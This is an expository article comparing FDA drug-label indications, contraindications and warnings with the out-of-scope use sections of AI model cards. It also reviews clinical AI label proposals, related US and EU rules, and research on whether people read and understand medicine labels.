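# Drug Label Indications and Contraindications as a Model for Use Restrictions in AI Model Cards

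## What are indications, contraindications and model cards?

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer drafts its label and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The label lists the drug's indications (the uses the FDA has approved) and its contraindications (the situations in which nobody should take the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit). A model card is a newer and usually shorter document that developers publish with an AI model. It describes how they trained the model, how well it performs, what they built it for and where they expect it to fail.

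With both drug labels and model cards, the maker hopes a text will influence how people use a product after its release. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well this works for medicines but have barely begun to do so for AI models, so the drug evidence is an obvious place to look for clues.

### The parts of a prescription label

The most important part of a drug's label is the prescribing information, or package insert, which can run to dozens of pages and is separate from the sticker on the bottle. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes it as a compilation of what a practitioner needs to use the drug safely and effectively, which FDA approves after analysing the manufacturer's application.

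The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets the layout of a drug label. The label opens with a summary, called the Highlights, which must include a statement that it omits information readers need. The full text follows in numbered sections, starting with a boxed warning if the drug has one. Indications are in section 1, dosing in section 2, tablet strengths in section 3, contraindications in section 4, and warnings and precautions in section 5.

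The indications section names the disease, condition or symptom that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses. For most drugs, the manufacturer must support every entry with adequate and well-controlled studies, and it may not suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the section must state that limit. When doctors commonly use a drug for something and the weight of evidence is against that use, FDA may require the section to state that evidence of safety or effectiveness for it is lacking.

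A contraindication is a much stronger statement than the absence of an indication. The regulation reserves it for situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, and it admits only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". For example, a manufacturer can list severe allergy to a drug as a contraindication only if such allergies have been demonstrated, not as a precaution. If there are no known contraindications, the section must contain only the word "None". FDA's guidance to manufacturers, *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), also allows a contraindication for a harm that nobody has yet observed in patients, if the drug's pharmacology makes the harm highly likely or animal studies raise substantial concern. "None" therefore means that no hazard has met these criteria so far, and the drug may still be unsafe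 for some people.

The threshold for a warning or precaution is lower than for a contraindication. A manufacturer must add a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even without proof. These entries tell a doctor what to watch for and how to manage it. FDA asks manufacturers to avoid empty phrases such as "use with caution" in this section, and to leave out "do not use" because it implies a contraindication. The heading and verb therefore convey information that a trained reader can interpret but a lay reader would probably miss. FDA may also require a warning about a use not listed on the label if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for it and that use carries a significant risk.

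The boxed warning is the most prominent warning FDA can require. It usually warns of a reaction so serious that every prescriber must weigh it, or a serious reaction that careful use can prevent. It can also mark a drug that FDA approved only with restrictions on its distribution or use. The box summarizes what the label explains in more detail under contraindications or warnings. Whether a boxed drug is off limits for a given patient depends on the content of the warning, though people easily mistake the box itself for a ban.

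### Who reads which document

FDA intends the prescribing information for doctors, pharmacists and other professionals, and patients may never see it. For some drugs, patients get a separate leaflet in plainer language. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* lists Medication Guides, Patient Package Inserts and Instructions for Use as the kinds of leaflet. A patient who misreads one still has a prescriber who chose the drug and a pharmacist who dispensed it.

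Someone buying a nonprescription drug has no such safeguard and relies on the Drug Facts label, a standard panel on the package with headings such as "Uses", "Warnings" and "Directions". The label gives contraindications in everyday words after the phrase "Do not use", and other lines tell people with particular conditions to ask a doctor first. Buyers have to recognise their own ailment, notice the exclusions and work out whether any apply to them.

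Researchers on nonprescription drugs distinguish label comprehension, self-selection and actual use, which people often group together as "following the label". Label comprehension is how well people can answer questions about a label with the label in front of them. Self-selection is whether they then correctly decide if the drug is right for them. Actual use is what they do with the drug at home. A person can pass the comprehension questions and still take a drug that the label rules out for them.

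### One label worked through

The label for metformin, a diabetes tablet, shows how the categories relate to each other. *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2026) is the version from A-S Medication Solutions, a company that repackages the drug. It took effect in February 2026, and its only indication is to improve blood sugar control, alongside diet and exercise, in people aged ten and over with type 2 diabetes.

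The metformin label lists three contraindications: hypersensitivity to metformin, metabolic acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood) and severe kidney impairment. It defines severe impairment as an eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, below 30 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so the drug accumulates when they fail. Metformin also reduces the liver's uptake of lactate, and lactate in the blood can then rise to a dangerous level. This condition, lactic acidosis, has killed some patients and is the subject of the label's boxed warning.

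The boxed warning also lists risk factors that are not contraindications, such as age over 65, heavy drinking, surgery and certain X-ray procedures. Most patients with one of these may still take the drug if their doctor takes precautions. The label's advice also varies with kidney function (eGFR). The label advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45. If a patient already taking it drops below 45, the doctor should weigh benefit against risk.

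Metformin's indication does not cover prediabetes, in which blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Prescribing it to a patient with prediabetes is therefore off-label use, which means use for a purpose, patient group or dose that the label does not list. Prediabetes is not a contraindication either, and the evidence for this use is good. *Metformin Prescription Orders among Patients with Prediabetes* (Khan, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2025) cites trials in which metformin cut the number of people who developed diabetes by about 30%. The American Diabetes Association recommends metformin for prediabetes especially in adults under 60 and people with more severe obesity.

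| Patient | Does the indication cover the use? | Is there a contraindication? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult with type 2 diabetes, healthy kidneys | Yes | No |
| Adult with type 2 diabetes, eGFR 40, not yet on metformin | Yes | No, but the label advises against starting |
| Adult with type 2 diabetes, eGFR 25 | The disease is listed | Yes |
| Adult with prediabetes, healthy kidneys | No | No |
| Adult with prediabetes, eGFR 25 | No | Yes |

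Indications and contraindications vary independently, so a patient can have the disease on the label and still be someone who must not take the drug. Off-label use is use that FDA has not judged safe and effective, whereas a contraindication records a judgement that the drug would do more harm than good. Much of the confusion in comparisons with AI comes from treating both as a single category, "outside the label".

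Leaving a use off a label may also discourage doctors from prescribing a drug that could help. Khan and colleagues studied records from a network of US clinics that serve poorer communities. Of 53,666 patients with prediabetes who had a follow-up visit and did not develop diabetes within five years, 6.1% were prescribed metformin. Among those who were both under 60 and severely obese, the group for whom guidelines most favour the drug, the figure was 9.4%. The researchers consider this too low, and the first barrier they list is that FDA has not approved metformin for prediabetes. Their data cannot show how much of the gap is due to the lack of approval.

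### Doctors may prescribe what manufacturers may not promote

Physicians may still legally prescribe metformin for prediabetes. FDA decides which drugs a company may sell and what the company may claim for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that the agency has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine, so a physician may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose FDA has never reviewed. FDA tells patients that providers generally may use approved drugs in unapproved ways when they judge it medically appropriate. Even prescribing against a contraindication is legal, according to the trade newsletter Pharmacist's Letter, but it can increase the prescriber's legal risk if a patient sues.

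Manufacturers work under tighter rules. A company that promotes its drug for an unlisted use is in effect marketing it for a new purpose without approval. FDA still allows some scientific exchange, and in January 2025 it issued guidance on what firms may send to doctors about unapproved uses. *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the central assurance that if a firm follows the recommendations, FDA does not intend to treat the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use.

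There are good arguments for this division of labour. A patient may have a disease for which no approved drug exists, or may have tried every approved drug without success. Manufacturers often test drugs only in adults, so labels give doctors little guidance on treating children. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than half of drug use in cancer care is off-label. FDA replies that a popular practice can still be wrong, and cites several accepted practices that later proved unsafe or ineffective. In one, doctors commonly prescribed antipsychotic drugs, generally approved for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, for behaviour problems without approval. Both sides are right about their own examples. "Off-label" covers uses supported by large trials as well as uses supported only by habit, so a reader can't tell from the term alone how much evidence there is for a use.

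### The model card

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model. Most of the template's nine sections cover how the developers built and tested the model, particularly whether it performs worse for some groups of people than for others. The final sections cover ethical considerations and caveats.

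The relevant section of a model card is "Intended Use", where developers state the primary intended uses, the primary intended users (such as hobbyists or businesses), and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list in the last field the contexts where people might be tempted to use the model but should not. One of their examples is a text model that is not meant for passages below a certain length. They took the idea from warnings on food and toys, though other writers have since used drug labels as the comparison.

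One of their sample cards describes a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Its intended uses include helping human moderators and giving people feedback as they write. Its out-of-scope uses include fully automated moderation and judging individuals. If a website let the classifier delete comments with no human check, that would be a warned-against use, meaning one listed as out of scope because the model is unfit for it or the stakes are too high. If a shop used it to find the angriest emails in its customer-service queue, that would be an unlisted use, meaning one listed as neither intended nor out of scope. The shop is in roughly the same position as the doctor with the prediabetic patient, except that it may have no trials to consult.

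A prohibited use is one that an AI developer forbids because it is harmful or malicious, however well the model performs. Drug labels have no close counterpart to this category. For example, a developer may forbid using a language model to write fraudulent emails because the model may be very good at it. Unlike a contraindication, which protects the patient who would take the drug, this kind of prohibition mostly protects other people from the user. "Off-label deployment" can refer to a use that is unlisted, warned against or prohibited, so writers need to specify which they mean before readers can tell whether the deployment is a problem.

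A model card mainly describes the model, and developers usually put prohibitions in a separate acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and prohibited uses. The card may link to this policy or repeat it. A licence is the legal instrument that gives other people the right to use, copy or modify the model. Many licences place no limits on purpose, but a behavioural-use licence grants these rights on condition that nobody uses the model for the purposes it lists. Meta released its Llama 3 models with a model card, an acceptable use policy and a licence that required compliance with the policy. How much force such licence conditions have in practice is a separate question.

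The model card as Mitchell and colleagues designed it also has no regulator like the FDA overseeing it. The developer decides which uses to list and how much evidence is enough, and no rule separates a demonstrated danger from a setting that nobody has tested, so both can end up under "out of scope". An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no equivalent of a prescriber either. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the model in a product or process, can deploy it with only the documents for guidance. In that respect, a deployer is more like someone reading a Drug Facts panel in a pharmacy aisle than a patient with a prescription.

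The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether drug labels, with their approved uses and evidence-based prohibitions, are a suitable model for restricting the use of AI models. The second is whether understanding a label predicts whether a person will use the product outside its terms. The second question matters even if drug labels are an unsuitable model, because much of the work on clearer model cards is done in the hope that deployers who understand a restriction will be more likely to respect it.

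## How have drug labels been used as a pattern for AI documentation?

Since Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, most proposals that draw on product labels have come from medicine, where doctors already know what to expect under a heading such as "Warnings". The proposals differ in how much of the drug label they keep.

### Duke's Model Facts label

In 2020 a group at Duke University published a one-page label for clinical AI. The idea came from a question about a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. The team that built the model meant it to prompt earlier palliative care and earlier talks about the goals of treatment, but someone at a planning meeting asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

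Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, explain why this could hurt patients. They cite a model that Microsoft researchers described in 2015, which predicted deaths among people with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to treat at home might have withheld the care that made these patients' risk look low. Using Duke's model for intensive care triage, an unlisted use that seemed harmless, could mislead in the same way, since a low predicted risk may reflect the treatment that similar patients received.

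The resulting "Model Facts" label imitates the product information that comes with food, drugs and devices. It has sections for the model's name and version, a summary, how it calculates a score, its validation and performance, "Uses and directions", and "Warnings". The first example covered Sepsis Watch, Duke's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The warnings restrict the model to settings where Duke had evaluated it. They also rule out using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically.

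Sendak and colleagues also wanted a committee to approve each model and its label, an idea they borrowed from the pharmacy committees that oversee medicines in hospitals. Unlike a drug label, which is the same in every pharmacy, their label would be local, so a hospital that adopted someone else's model would need a new label with performance figures for its own patients.

In *AI Transparency* (ACR Bulletin, 2021), an article for members of the American College of Radiology, Sendak and two Duke colleagues report that clinicians who had gained experience with a tool for one task began to consider using it for others. Some users also overestimated what a tool did. One believed that the sepsis model read all the doctors' notes, when it used only structured data such as vital signs and medications. A list of inputs on a label can correct this kind of mistake. It is harder to know whether the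 list also stops people from trying the tool on a new task, and the article includes no measurements.

Sendak and colleagues called for rigorous testing of their design before anyone adopted it. They pointed to "drug facts boxes", short summaries of a drug's benefits and harms that other researchers had tested in several randomised trials.

### Food labels, drug labels and the responsible use label

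In *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023), law professor Sara Gerke proposes a label that looks like those on food packaging. The paper opens with an imaginary dermatologist whose software misses an early melanoma in a Black patient. The developer had trained the software mainly on images of white skin and had not disclosed this in the labelling. Gerke finds no labelling standards specific to AI medical devices and proposes eleven kinds of information to include, among them indications for use, validation and performance, details of the data sets, instructions for preparing and applying the model, and a combined entry for limitations, warnings and precautions. She also wants the label to be updated whenever a model that keeps learning changes. A later article, *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine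 Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (2025), adds a front-of-package label and an app, again modelled on food labelling.

Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT followed the prescription label most closely. Their 2024 commentary in *Nature Computational Science* proposed a "responsible use" label with eight components. The examples below about billing, referrals and Covid-19 come from Ghassemi's interview about the idea in MIT News' *3 Questions*.

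| Component | Nearest part of a prescription label | What it could contain for an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved usage | Indications | A task the developer has evaluated, such as drafting billing codes from a patient's notes |
| Unapproved usage | None | A task the model could do but should not, such as deciding who gets referred to a specialist |
| Ingredients | Description of the drug | Where the training data came from, and whether they include the Covid-19 period |
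| Completed studies | Clinical studies | Evaluations of the model, with their dates and places |
| Potential side effects | Adverse reactions, in everyday words | Known errors, such as overbilling for certain conditions |
| Adverse reactions | Adverse reactions | Harm to patients that such errors cause |
| Warnings and precautions | Warnings and precautions | The risk that performance drops at another hospital |
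| Use in specific populations | Use in specific populations | Differences in performance between groups of patients |

Unlike a real drug label, this list has no entry for contraindications, and it has an entry for unapproved uses, which a drug label mentions only in particular cases. "Unapproved usage" could therefore include both untested uses and uses that tests have shown to be dangerous. The word "approved" is also unclear, because no regulator approves most of these uses. Ghassemi suggests that developers and deployers write the first version and that someone, perhaps an agency of the US Department of Health and Human Services, validate the claims before deployment.

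Nsoesie and Ghassemi argue that the label makes adopters consider how their use deviates from the prescribed ones and "forces them to take responsibility" (quoted in Eva, 2024, *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*). It does seem that a hospital that used the billing model to decide on referrals could no longer plead ignorance, but holding it to account would also require another party to notice the deviation and be able to act on it. The argument could also help careless developers, who might list every risky use as unapproved and leave hospitals to answer for the rest. Gerke raises a related concern when she asks when disclosure stops being an acceptable excuse for a poorly designed device.

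Ghassemi also argues that a developer who expects to disclose the training data will think harder about collecting it, an effect that does not depend on anyone reading the label. She says, for example, that she would not want to admit that she had trained a model only on conversations with male chatbot users.

Other proposals borrow different parts of drug regulation. A European study of AI in clinical practice, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, calls for mandatory documentation like the leaflet in a medicine packet. *Striking a Balance* proposes "permitted claims" for AI health tools, which would require developers claiming a benefit to show what kind of evidence supports it, such as randomised trials or real-world data. Of all the proposals, permitted claims are the closest to FDA's evidence rule for indications.

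### From proposal to template

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group, has turned these ideas into a form for vendors to fill in. The draft of CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has a "Uses and Directions" section for the intended use and workflow, intended users, target patients, and "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases". A "Warnings" section covers known risks, biases and a clinical risk level. CHAI calls the card a nutrition label, but these two headings look more like those on a medicine packet. By March 2025, 36 health systems and AI suppliers were moving ahead with it, according to CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025).

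The template has fields for test results on usefulness, fairness and safety, along with the type of test and a description of the testing data for each. However, it has no field for which result, if any, justifies an out-of-scope entry. A vendor could complete every field and a hospital still couldn't tell whether a restriction came from a failed test or from legal caution.

Gilbert, Adler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* that for model cards and nutrition labels in health AI to be useful and safe, developers need to integrate them with regulation, link them to deeper layers of open and detailed information about the model, and improve them through testing with users. The layers matter because patients, clinicians and deployers need different information. Drug labelling already has such layers, from the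 Highlights to the patient leaflet.

Radiology illustrates the case for user testing and regulation. Vendors already publish statements of intended use, but a heading for intended use does not tell them how precise to be. *How AI should be used in radiology* reviewed such statements for commercial AI products and found a significant number incomplete or ambiguous, which, according to the paper, raises the risk of off-label use.

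### Which laws require developers to disclose uses?

Duke's Model Facts label briefly influenced American regulation. In late 2023 the US government finalised HTI-1, a rule on software for electronic health records. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule's disclosure duties as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The rule cited Model Facts several times, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The institute then added fields to its template to match the rule.

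From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified records software had to disclose 31 "source attributes". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists several, including the intended use, the target patients and users, known risks, the training data and the process for external validation. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, called these disclosure rules its AI "model card" requirements. In a letter to the agency, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

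The model-card requirements will have lasted just under two years. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria and ending the model-card requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still ends the model-card requirements, as Pennic (2026) reported in October in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office.

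ONC's reasons bear on whether labels work. When it proposed the rule, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, reports that the agency said clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

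Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams who buy AI tools and check their safety, and Nonalgorithmic agrees. Such a team could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. This answers the point about clinicians well, although Duke designed its label for clinicians. Low readership at the bedside is evidence against using a card to guide individual decisions, but it is little evidence against the card's value to a purchasing committee. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA's device review, so hospitals that want the 31 attributes will have to write them into their contracts.

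The EU's AI Act borrows "instructions for use" from product safety law. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to tell deployers its intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

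A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and its duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers must tell companies that build on a model which tasks the model is intended for and which acceptable use policy applies. The Act exempts free and open-source models with public parameters from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the duty does not cover many of the open-weight models whose model card is the deployer's only guide.

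California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, has no such exemption. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. The developer still chooses the restrictions, and the law sets no standard of evidence like the one FDA applies to a contraindication.

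### What "out of scope" leaves unclear

The model card template from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, has one main section for restrictions, called out-of-scope use. It covers misuse, malicious use and uses that the model will not work well for. Prohibited uses, which drug labels hardly address, therefore appear under the same heading as uses that the developer only warns against.

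In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) analysed 265 documents from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They compare the use restrictions in these documents to warnings about off-label use of medicines. They sorted the restrictions by hand. One group covered out-of-scope uses, where the developer had not designed the model for the situation or the stakes seemed too high. Another covered deliberate misuse, and a third covered licences, laws and policies.

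The table below groups statements that Gao and colleagues quote or describe, and the warnings on Duke's Sepsis Watch label, by the kind of restriction they impose.

| Model | Restriction | Kind | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis Watch | Not in intensive care without further evaluation | Warned against | Needs more evaluation |
| Sepsis Watch | Only in settings where Duke evaluated it | Warned against, but covers every untested setting | No evaluation elsewhere |
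| Falcon-180B, a large language model | No production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation | Warned against, on a condition | None |
| NLLB-200, a translation model | Not released for production deployment | Warned against, though it could be read as a prohibition | It is a research model |
| A model that generates content | Not for factual or true representations of people or events | Warned against | Training did not aim at this |
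| A classifier that infers personality from text | Not for critical decisions about people in employment, education or law | Warned against | High stakes |
| Various models | No harmful content, disinformation or invasion of privacy | Prohibited | Harm to others |
| KoalaAI's text moderation model | Users should respect privacy and obey the relevant laws | Prohibited, but the laws are not named | Legal duty |

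Every row in the table comes from a written restriction, so none shows an unlisted use. A broad restriction can leave no uses unlisted. Duke's warning to use Sepsis Watch only where it has been evaluated covers every new setting, even one where the model would work well. Prediabetes, by contrast, is an unlisted use of metformin because the drug's label neither includes it as an indication nor warns against it.

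The Falcon-180B statement is an example of a restriction that is hard to apply. Suppose an insurer wants to use the model to answer customers' questions about claims. The statement rules out this use unless the insurer has assessed the risks adequately. The insurer has to decide for itself what counts as adequate, and it will probably decide that its own assessment qualifies. Metformin's kidney contraindication, by contrast, gives a doctor a number to check that doesn't depend on how confident the doctor is.

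None of the restrictions that Gao and colleagues quote cites a test result. Some give a reason, such as the purpose of the training, but a reader cannot tell from it how often or how badly the model fails. Such restrictions resemble a missing indication more than a contraindication, even when worded as firmly as "should not be used". Prohibitions are different because they do not depend on how well the model performs.

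Some developers have evidence that could support a firmer warning, but they present it as a description of the model's flaws. Gao and colleagues found a card for a toxic-comment classifier that tabulated its performance across ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Another card, for the language model ALBERT, used worked examples to show gender bias. If the table showed that the classifier often mistook harmless comments about one group for abuse, its developer could cite the error rate and warn against automatically deleting flagged comments about that group. A forum owner could then distinguish that warning from a note that the classifier was untested on, say, medical forums, and from a ban on using it to silence critics.

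## Do people read and understand medicine labels?

A restriction on a drug label or an AI model card cannot guide people who never read it, however precisely it is worded. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, reviewed the American research and found that fewer than half of consumers read the whole label before taking a nonprescription drug. In one study, 48% of people said they always read the instructions on a pain reliever before using it. In another, 42% said they read everything on the label when they first took a drug, but only 26% said they read the active ingredients. Taken literally, those last two answers conflict, because anyone who reads everything also reads the ingredients, so self-reports are at best a rough measure of what people read.

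Eye-tracking studies avoid this problem by recording where people look. They suggest that consumers spend less time looking at the warnings than at other parts of the package, such as the brand name.

### Which parts do people skip?

Several newer surveys cover other countries and other kinds of label. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that supports FDA, reports a US poll and focus groups that it ran with patients and health professionals in *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025). Kim, Suh and colleagues surveyed South Koreans for *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* (2022), and Taylor, Ayosanmi and colleagues surveyed Canadians for *Consumer Likelihood to Seek Information on OTC Medicines* (2023). For *Association between health literacy and medication comprehension*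 (2023), Masumoto, Yamakawa and colleagues approached customers in Japanese drugstores and tested them on a leaflet.

| Source | Country and sample | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reagan-Udall Foundation | United States, 2,063 adults, online | Whether people typically read the insert that comes with a prescription drug | 58% said yes |
| Kim and colleagues | South Korea, 375 adults in the Seoul area | How much of each part of a nonprescription label people say they read, from 0 (none) to 100 (all) | Uses and dosage 84, cautions and warnings 54, ingredients and dosage form 40 |
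| Taylor and colleagues | Canada, 575 adults in Saskatchewan | Likelihood of looking for information before buying, from 1 to 10 | Nonprescription medicines 5.0, other household products 4.1 |
| Masumoto and colleagues | Japan, 140 drugstore customers | Questions about the insert for famotidine, a stomach medicine | 57.5% correct on average |

The Korean figures are the most useful here because they cover each part of the label separately. Respondents read most of the indications and dosage instructions, but only about half of the cautions and warnings, which include the contraindications.

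Canadian respondents were about as likely to look for information on a headache medicine (4.8) as on many ordinary purchases. The medicine scored lower than a coffee maker (5.7) and only one point higher than shampoo. The low score may partly reflect people who have bought the same tablets for years and already read about them. The results may also not represent Canadians in general, since respondents were 63 years old on average and four in five of the people invited did not answer.

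The share of people who say they read labels depends heavily on how the question is worded and what moment it asks about. Taylor and colleagues cite an industry report in which 91% of Canadians claimed to read the label carefully before using a product for the first time, but also figures showing that only 18% read the directions when first buying one. Some people may buy first and read at home, but the 91% is probably also inflated by people giving the answer that sounds responsible. In the American focus groups and listening sessions, where a moderator could ask follow-up questions, more than half of the 30 patients admitted that they did not read everything, and some threw the papers away immediately.

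People who read the label when they buy a medicine may no longer have the warnings to check if they later develop a new illness or start a second drug. In one study that Catlin and Brass describe, 80% of participants said they were unlikely to keep the carton once they had started the medicine.

### Why are warnings hard to understand?

Many people who do read a warning misinterpret it. For *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed eight common prescription bottle warnings to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Louisiana and asked what each one meant. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every part of the message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the warnings, by the patient's reading level in US school grades.

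| Warning | 6th grade or below | 7th to 8th grade | 9th grade or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take with food | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication | 42% | 65% | 60% |
| For external use only | 8% | 64% | 78% |
| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to sunlight (shortened) | 4% | 36% | 35% |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour of the medicine (shortened) | 0% | 6% | 14% |

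Difficult text accounts for much of the variation. After adjustment for literacy, age and other factors, the odds of misinterpreting a warning were about 13 times higher if its text was at eighth-grade level or above than if it was at third-grade level or below. Strict scoring probably lowered the results for the longest warnings, since every extra item gave patients another chance to leave something out. But it doesn't explain why more than four in ten patients got the alcohol warning wrong, since that warning contains a single instruction. One patient took "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" to mean that the pill should be chewed and crushed first.

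Short words do not guarantee that people will understand a label. "For external use only" is written at a first-grade level, yet hardly any of the weakest readers understood it. Davis and colleagues suggest that the phrase confuses people because it doesn't tell them what to do and uses an unfamiliar idea. "Put this on your skin. Do not swallow it" would be longer but probably clearer.

Technical vocabulary is another obstacle. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their knowledge of the 100 most frequent words on Korean nonprescription labels. Participants reported not knowing 20% of the words on average, even though 71% of them had a college-level education. The hardest words described side effects, formulations and diseases, such as "cyanosis" (a bluish skin colour caused by lack of oxygen) and "enteric coating". Because participants rated themselves, the true share of unknown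 words could be higher.

Small type makes these problems worse, particularly for older people. FDA's guidelines specify 6-point type for the body of the Drug Facts panel. In one study that Catlin and Brass cite, older adults understood labels better in 7-point or 10-point type than in 4-point type.

Researchers often attribute differences between readers to health literacy, the capacity to obtain, process and understand the health information needed for sensible decisions. In the Japanese study, each extra point on a 14-to-70-point health literacy scale was associated with about one more percentage point of correct answers, after adjusting for age, sex, education and income. Results were associated with the ability to get information from other people and to judge it critically, but not with basic reading skill. That analysis included only 94 people, so it could have missed a modest effect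 of reading skill. The test was also unusually demanding, because participants had to say what they would do in a given situation and why, and an answer counted only if both parts were right.

People also overrate their own understanding. In the American poll, 78% said the important information about their medicines was easy to find and understand, but only 36% found the information on drug interactions clear. Patients in the focus groups rated their understanding at 4 out of 5, while health professionals rated patients' understanding at 2.55. When the moderator asked the patients to find specific facts in the papers for their own medicines, many missed important details. One discovered they had been eating a food that the papers advised against.

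### Repeating an instruction is easier than applying it

Terry Davis of Louisiana State University, who led the study of warnings, also led the best-known study of dosing instructions, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2006 and described in MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*. The researchers showed five labelled medicines to 395 patients at three clinics that mainly served poor communities, and asked how they would take each one. About 46% misunderstood at least one label. Even among patients with adequate literacy, 38% did, according to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*.

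One bottle carried the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", which 84% of all patients could state correctly. The researchers then tested whether patients could count out the tablets for one day. The correct count of four was given by 80% of patients with adequate literacy, 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those with low literacy. Weighted by group size, about two-thirds of the sample counted correctly.

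The researchers acknowledged that the counting task may have tested numeracy more than reading. The gap still matters because a patient who can recite the rule but miscounts the tablets will take the wrong dose. A test in which people only restate a rule will therefore overestimate how many can apply it. Davis's study did not record what patients did at home, so the real error rate could be higher or lower. Patients who had taken a drug for years might manage better at home than in an interview.

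Rewording the instruction can make it much easier to follow. *Health Literacy and Prescribing*, an article for family doctors, describes a similar exercise in which 37% of people with limited health literacy and 71% of those with adequate health literacy counted out the right number of pills. When the instruction was changed to "take two pills with breakfast and two pills with dinner", the figures rose to 76% and 92%. With the new wording, patients don't have to multiply, and each dose is tied to a daily meal.

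### Can better design fix the problem?

Saif, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, reviewed 14 studies that compared label designs, and 13 found a significant effect on understanding. Plain and explicit wording, pictures, white space and larger type helped most. In one study, 76% of patients understood a standard warning about harm to unborn babies. Simpler text alone raised this to 79%, and adding an icon to the simpler text raised it to 94%.

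Pictures need testing too. Nearly half of the Korean participants misunderstood the symbol for "May cause bleeding", although 99% understood the one for "Do not take if pregnant or planning pregnancy".

Only three of the 14 studies measured safety, through dosing errors or whether patients took their medicine as directed. One of them tested a "Take-Wait-Stop" label, which split the dosing instruction into those three steps. With the new label, 14% of people exceeded the maximum daily dose, compared with 32% with the standard one. However, about a fifth of people in both groups took doses too close together, so the redesign seems to have reduced only the first error.

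Simplification does not always help the people who need it most. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a trial with 76 hospital patients that replaced instructions such as "Take two twice daily" with separate morning and evening doses. Patients with limited health literacy gained no additional benefit. Those who said they found instructions hard to understand scored better, but a subgroup result in a trial this small could easily be due to chance.

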